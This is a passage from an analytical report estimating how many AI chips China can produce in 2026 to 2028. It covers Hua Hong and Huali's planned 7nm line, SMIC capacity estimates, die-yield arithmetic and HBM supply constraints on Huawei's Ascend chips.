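Buying Huali Micro paid off quickly even without a 7nm line. Hua Hong Semiconductor's results announcement of 5 November, *二零二六年第三季度業績公佈* (2026), gives figures with and without its new subsidiary:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Without Huali Micro | With Huali Micro |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $803 million | $987 million |
| Gross margin | 19.9% | 24.6% |
| Profit for the company's shareholders | $69 million | $123 million |

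Huali Micro thus provided about 44 per cent of the quarter's profit, while the new shares issued in return equal just under 10 per cent of the enlarged company. The age of its plant helps explain the difference. Fab 5's machines cost 14 billion yuan, but their book value had fallen to 1.4 billion by the end of 2025, so little depreciation is left to deduct from profits.

The announcement does not mention 7nm. The closest it comes is a standard description of Hua Hong Group as an owner of China's mainstream technology for advanced chipmaking. Hua Hong Semiconductor's chairman and president, Bai Peng, said AI-related products were driving demand for chips worldwide, but the products he highlighted were microcontrollers, flash memory, power management and power devices. The company lists only one 300 mm plant in Shanghai, which must be Fab 5. It is also expanding in Wuxi, so the $572 million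 it invested in its 300 mm business during the quarter is not evidence of spending on Fab 6.

Huali Micro's past accounts don't help track the 7nm project either. For the purchase, the accounting firm Da Hua (2026) audited "simulated" accounts for 2024 and 2025, presumably drawn up as if the split had already happened.

Even a successful 7nm line would barely show up in Hua Hong Semiconductor's future results. The company would not add Huali IC's revenue to its own, because Huali IC is a sister company rather than a subsidiary. Sales of 7nm wafers to Huawei or Biren would go into the accounts of Huali IC and its parents. Hua Hong Semiconductor would report any dealings with Huali IC, such as the purchase of the camera-sensor machines, and perhaps a dividend or a change in the value of its small stake in Huali IC.

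The group could still sell Huali IC to the listed company, or list Company A separately. Either step would probably require the group to publish the finances of a plant whose owner it has so far tried not to identify.

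## How many AI chips the planned line could add by the end of 2026 and after

Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali planned an initial 7nm capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, and more later. By early December, there appeared to be no public report that Huali had reached, missed or changed this target.

Even if the line is on schedule, it will add almost no AI chips in 2026. Each 7nm wafer takes months to finish, so a line that first reaches 3,000 wafers a month in December would deliver those wafers in 2027.

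The large expansion that Hua Hong has announced is separate from the 7nm project at Fab 6. TrendForce's *China’s 2nd-largest Foundry Hua Hong Unveils US$2B Wuxi Expansion* (2026) describes a new line in Wuxi with capacity for 55,000 wafers of speciality chips a month.

### From wafers to finished chips

The following example estimates how many AI chips a few thousand wafers could yield. It assumes 3,000 wafers a month and a chip with two 400 mm² logic dies, like Huawei's Ascend 950. It is not a forecast, because Huali has not published its exact capacity or defect density.

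1. **Dies on a wafer.** A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 177 dies of 400 mm² if none were lost at the edge. A common approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim: dies = πr² / A − 2πr / √(2A), where r is the wafer's radius and A the die's area. The second term is 33, which leaves about 143 whole dies.
2. **Dies that work.** With 0.2 defects per cm², the simple yield formula gives a yield of 45 per cent for a 4 cm² die, or about 64 good dies per wafer. With 0.5 defects per cm², the yield is 14 per cent, or about 19 good dies.
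3. **Chips in a year.** At the lower defect density, 3,000 wafers give about 193,000 good dies a month. That is enough for 96,000 chips a month, or 1.16 million a year. At the higher density, the same wafers are enough for about 350,000 chips a year.
4. **Packaging.** Some chips fail when the manufacturer joins the dies to each other and to their memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent survive. Industry sources told the Washington think tank CSIS that the figure for the Ascend 910C was about 75 per cent, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

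The table repeats the calculation for four defect densities, with a packaging yield of 80 per cent:

| Defects per cm² | Share of dies that work | Good dies per wafer | Chips a year before packaging | Chips a year after packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 64 | 1,160,000 | 930,000 |
| 0.32 | 28% | 40 | 720,000 | 570,000 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 19 | 350,000 | 280,000 |
| 1.0 | 2% | 2.6 | 47,000 | 38,000 |

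Step 3 divides the number of good dies by two because a manufacturer can test dies before packaging and use only the ones that work, so a bad die doesn't ruin a good one. A packaging failure costs more than a bad die because it can waste two good dies and all the memory beside them.

The number of chips is proportional to both the number of wafers and the yield, but yield matters more here because it could vary much more. "A few thousand" might mean 2,000 wafers or 5,000, a factor of 2.5. Output at 0.2 defects per cm² would be 3.3 times what it would be at 0.5, and about 25 times what it would be at 1.0.

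Improving yield would also probably cost less than adding wafers. To get from 350,000 chips a year to 1.16 million by adding wafers, Huali would need a line that can process about 10,000 wafers a month. At Gartner's 2016 estimate of equipment costs, the extra capacity of 7,000 wafers a month would cost about $1.1 billion, and US restrictions would make some of the machines hard to buy. Reducing defects mostly takes engineers, time and wafers to experiment on, though good inspection machines help a great deal.

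New lines usually have many more defects than mature ones, so Huali's first year is more likely to resemble the lower half of the table. Huawei could do somewhat better than these figures by selling dies with a few faulty parts switched off.

### How much SMIC can make

Estimates of SMIC's 7nm capacity differ by a factor of two or more. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put SMIC's advanced capacity for that year at nearly 50,000 wafers a month. That September, Patel and colleagues, also writing for SemiAnalysis, gave a slightly lower figure that they called conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources gave a much lower figure for all of China, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* also includes estimates from UBS.

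| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Later | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at year-end | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
| Nikkei | – | Fewer than 20,000 | 100,000 within one to two years (goal) | China's output of 7nm and 5nm-class chips |
| UBS | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 (goal) | "Advanced" capacity at several Chinese fabs |

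The UBS figures are the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware takes them as total capacity at 28nm and below, in which case the 7nm part would be considerably smaller. But UBS's note says "capacity expansion", which could mean the capacity added each year. That reading fits the goal for 2027 better, because if the figures are totals, Chinese fabs would have to add capacity for about 100,000 wafers a month in 2027 alone.

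Nikkei and SemiAnalysis probably disagree about how much 7nm capacity SMIC has, rather than how much of it is idle. SMIC used about 94 per cent of its capacity across all processes in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). AnySilicon puts that total capacity at 1.097 million 200 mm wafers a month, equivalent to about 490,000 wafers of 300 mm, so capacity for about 29,000 of the larger wafers was idle. If SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm but processed fewer than 20,000, its 7nm lines would account for nearly all of that idle capacity, which seems unlikely. This assumes that SMIC's published totals include its 7nm lines.

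Part of the disagreement may come from machines that SMIC owns but can't use yet. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not have the supporting equipment to form production lines that year. Capacity estimates based on purchases of the key machines would therefore be too high.

Huali's first line would be small by any of these estimates. Its 3,000 wafers a month would be 15 per cent of Nikkei's upper figure for China and 5 per cent of what Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026. They expect SMIC to add 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, nearly seven times the capacity of Huali's whole line. According to heise online, TSMC handles about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its processes.

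Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers pursuing SMIC's 7nm capacity in July. One of them, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC would have to rebalance its commitments to other important customers to give Cambricon a larger share. Even a small second foundry could be valuable to companies competing for this capacity.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

The number of AI chips China can make also depends on memory. The most detailed public estimate of Huawei's output, by Epoch AI, is based mainly on the memory Huawei can obtain. For each source of memory, Epoch AI works out which Ascend chip could use it and how many of those chips it would supply:

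| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million, up from about 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, after selling 4.5 million the year before.

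Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Epoch AI converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. The conversion is based mostly on peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, and the total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of one. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are then equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's by this measure, which leaves out differences in software, memory and networking.

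The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many Ascend chips Huawei expected to ship. The match is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would give, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT made enough ordinary memory for hundreds of thousands of them. The smuggling figures are even less certain, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and it calls the result highly speculative.

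### China's supply of HBM

Without foreign memory, Huawei would have enough HBM for only 240,000 of those chips. It has relied on a stockpile from before December 2024, when the United States restricted HBM exports to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026.

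CXMT is the main hope for replacing it. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many wafers a month it devotes to HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Wang and colleagues assume that 35 per cent of the memory dies on those wafers work and that 70 per cent of those survive stacking and packaging, so only about a quarter of the potential HBM output is currently usable. A stack contains eight or more dies, and heat or pressure can crack or warp them as CXMT bonds them together.

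CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. Memory is so scarce that ordinary chips earn it higher margins, and a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits. CXMT did not mention an HBM project in the documents for its share sale. Wang and colleagues therefore assume in their forecast that the Chinese government will press the company to make more HBM than it otherwise would. If the government presses less hard, Huawei will get less memory in 2027 and 2028.

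The estimate for 2026 depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its 30,000-wafer rate only at the end of the year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip. These two assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. If CXMT expanded early in the year, Huawei could have enough HBM for hundreds of thousands more chips.

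### Is memory or logic the tighter limit?

Epoch AI does not test whether Huawei has enough logic dies. It says in a footnote that it assumes HBM is the limit through 2028, and that its figures for Chinese-made HBM would become upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first.

Patel and colleagues make the strongest case that memory is the main constraint. They estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 but had enough logic for 1.175 million. For 2026, they thought there would be enough logic for more than 5 million 910Cs but enough Chinese HBM for only about 300,000. They also pointed out that in trade talks, China had asked the US to relax controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. Chinese officials presumably thought HBM was what China needed most.

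Huawei's choice of slower memory for the 950PR also suggests that HBM is scarce. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* describes reports from July 2026 that Huawei was building memory plants with SwaySure to secure its own HBM, though Huawei denies this.

But the 950PR also weakens the case that HBM limits the total number of chips, because each one still needs two logic dies but no HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered ordinary memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei then planned to use ordinary memory in half of its 2026 output.

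The case that logic is a tighter constraint than memory relies more on signs of scarcity than on a count. Liang and Li called SMIC's capacity the more immediate constraint, but they were comparing it with chip design, not memory. Tom's Hardware is more direct in its Cambricon article, where it expects SMIC's capacity and yields to determine how far Cambricon can expand and treats HBM as a second hurdle.

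In December 2025, Chris McGuire argued in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than its current best, possibly because of manufacturing problems at SMIC. The 950's smaller dies would also suggest such problems if Huawei chose them to improve yield. Poor yields mean that Huawei needs more wafers to make the same number of chips, though they do not prove that SMIC has too few.

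Two other reports show that chips are short, but not whether Huawei lacks memory, logic or packaging. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out there by late August. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names both lithography equipment and memory production as hard bottlenecks.

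### What would make each side right

Which side is right depends largely on SMIC's yield and on which estimate of its capacity is correct. The table gives a rough estimate of how many SMIC wafers three large products would need in a year like 2026. It uses Epoch AI's total of 1.07 million Ascend 950s and assumes 30 million Huawei phone processors of 140 mm² each. It also assumes that each Cambricon chip needs as much logic as an Ascend 950 and that 80 per cent of AI chips survive packaging.

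| Product | Wafers a month at 0.2 defects per cm² | Wafers a month at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million phone processors | 7,400 | 11,200 |
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 3,500 | 11,500 |
| 500,000 Cambricon chips | 1,600 | 5,400 |
| **Total** | **12,500** | **28,100** |

If SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month, it can make all three products at either 0.2 or 0.5 defects per cm² and have more than half its capacity left. HBM is then very likely the tighter limit, as Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis believe. If SMIC can process only 20,000, it can still make all three at 0.2 defects per cm², but at 0.5 it would need another 8,100 wafers a month, so logic would be the limit.

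The real requirement is higher because the table leaves out the other designers and Huawei's 910Cs. The 910C needs a particularly large number of wafers because its dies are larger. At 0.2 defects per cm², 430,000 of these chips would need about 4,200 wafers a month if SMIC made all the dies, although Huawei still had some from TSMC.

Different companies can also face different limits. Huawei is SMIC's largest 7nm customer and, in Epoch AI's model, receives 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Smaller designers may not get enough 7nm wafers or HBM. HBM could therefore limit how many of its best chips Huawei can make, while a wafer shortage limits Cambricon or Biren.

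HBM supply probably limited output of Huawei's most capable chips more than logic wafers did in 2026. It is much less clear that memory limited the total number of Chinese AI chips, because Nikkei's figure for logic output is low enough that wafers would be scarce at plausible yields, and Huawei can sell chips without HBM, as it has with the 950PR.

### What Huali could add in 2027 and 2028

If Huali reaches 3,000 wafers a month at the start of January 2027 and stays there, 2027 will not be a full year of finished chips. Assuming logic wafers take the same five months that Epoch AI allows for memory, only those started by the end of July would become chips that year. The table gives the resulting output if Huali made only dies like the Ascend 950's and 80 per cent of the chips survived packaging:

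| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at 0.2 defects per cm² | 540,000 | 930,000 |
| Chips at 0.5 defects per cm² | 160,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 80,000 to 270,000 | 140,000 to 470,000 |

These figures exclude Huali's plan to expand further, because Reuters' sources gave no size or date for it. Each additional 1,000 wafers a month would add a third to the figures.

If logic chip production is what limits China's output of AI chips, all of these chips would add to that output. The line's 2027 output would equal between a tenth and a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026, though the line would have only 5 per cent of SMIC's forecast capacity. The share is this high because the example assumes that Huali's line makes only AI chips, while SMIC also makes phone processors and other products. If the line made both Ascend and Kirin chips, it would add fewer AI chips.

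If HBM supply is the limit, Huali will add few or no chips that need HBM in 2027. HBM may become scarcer relative to logic that year, because the foreign stockpile that supported most of the 430,000 910Cs will be gone. Finishing 540,000 950DTs would take more than twice as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese makers in 2026. CXMT's HBM output should grow a lot in 2027, but SMIC could probably make enough logic dies to use it. Giving Huali's wafers to Biren would not raise the total either if Biren then needed HBM that would otherwise have gone to Huawei or Cambricon.

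Huali would still be useful for chips with ordinary memory. Huawei could use Huali's dies for more 950PRs, or use them for phones and free SMIC's wafers for other customers. However, Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that Huawei plans to keep using slower memory, although a severe shortage could change that. Ordinary memory is also scarce, and Wang and colleagues expect the worldwide shortage to get worse in 2027.

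The two views are closer for 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM could then support Huawei chips with the combined computing power of just under a million H100s. That would be roughly a million Ascend 960s, since the 960 should be twice as powerful as the 950. Because the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, it will probably need about twice as much logic silicon. A million 960s would take about 6,500 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per cm² and 21,500 at 0.5. Huali's 3,000 wafers a month could supply 14 to 46 per cent of that.

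Huawei's need for Hua Hong's output depends on SMIC's expansion. SMIC could meet Huawei's needs alone if it reached the 80,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, but not if it remained near 20,000 and yields stayed poor. Epoch AI also notes that Huawei could stretch its HBM supply by pairing each gigabyte with more computing power, but this would take more logic per chip and could make SMIC's wafers the bottleneck.

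A large new supply of HBM would have the same effect. In an extreme case that Epoch AI considers but calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Making the logic dies for those chips would take about 71,000 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per cm², nearly all of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027, or about 235,000 at 0.5. Huali's first line could supply only a small part of that.

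China's output would still be far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028. Huali's 3,000 wafers a month would add the equivalent of about half a per cent of that, assuming the lower defect density and even if Huawei had all the memory it needed.
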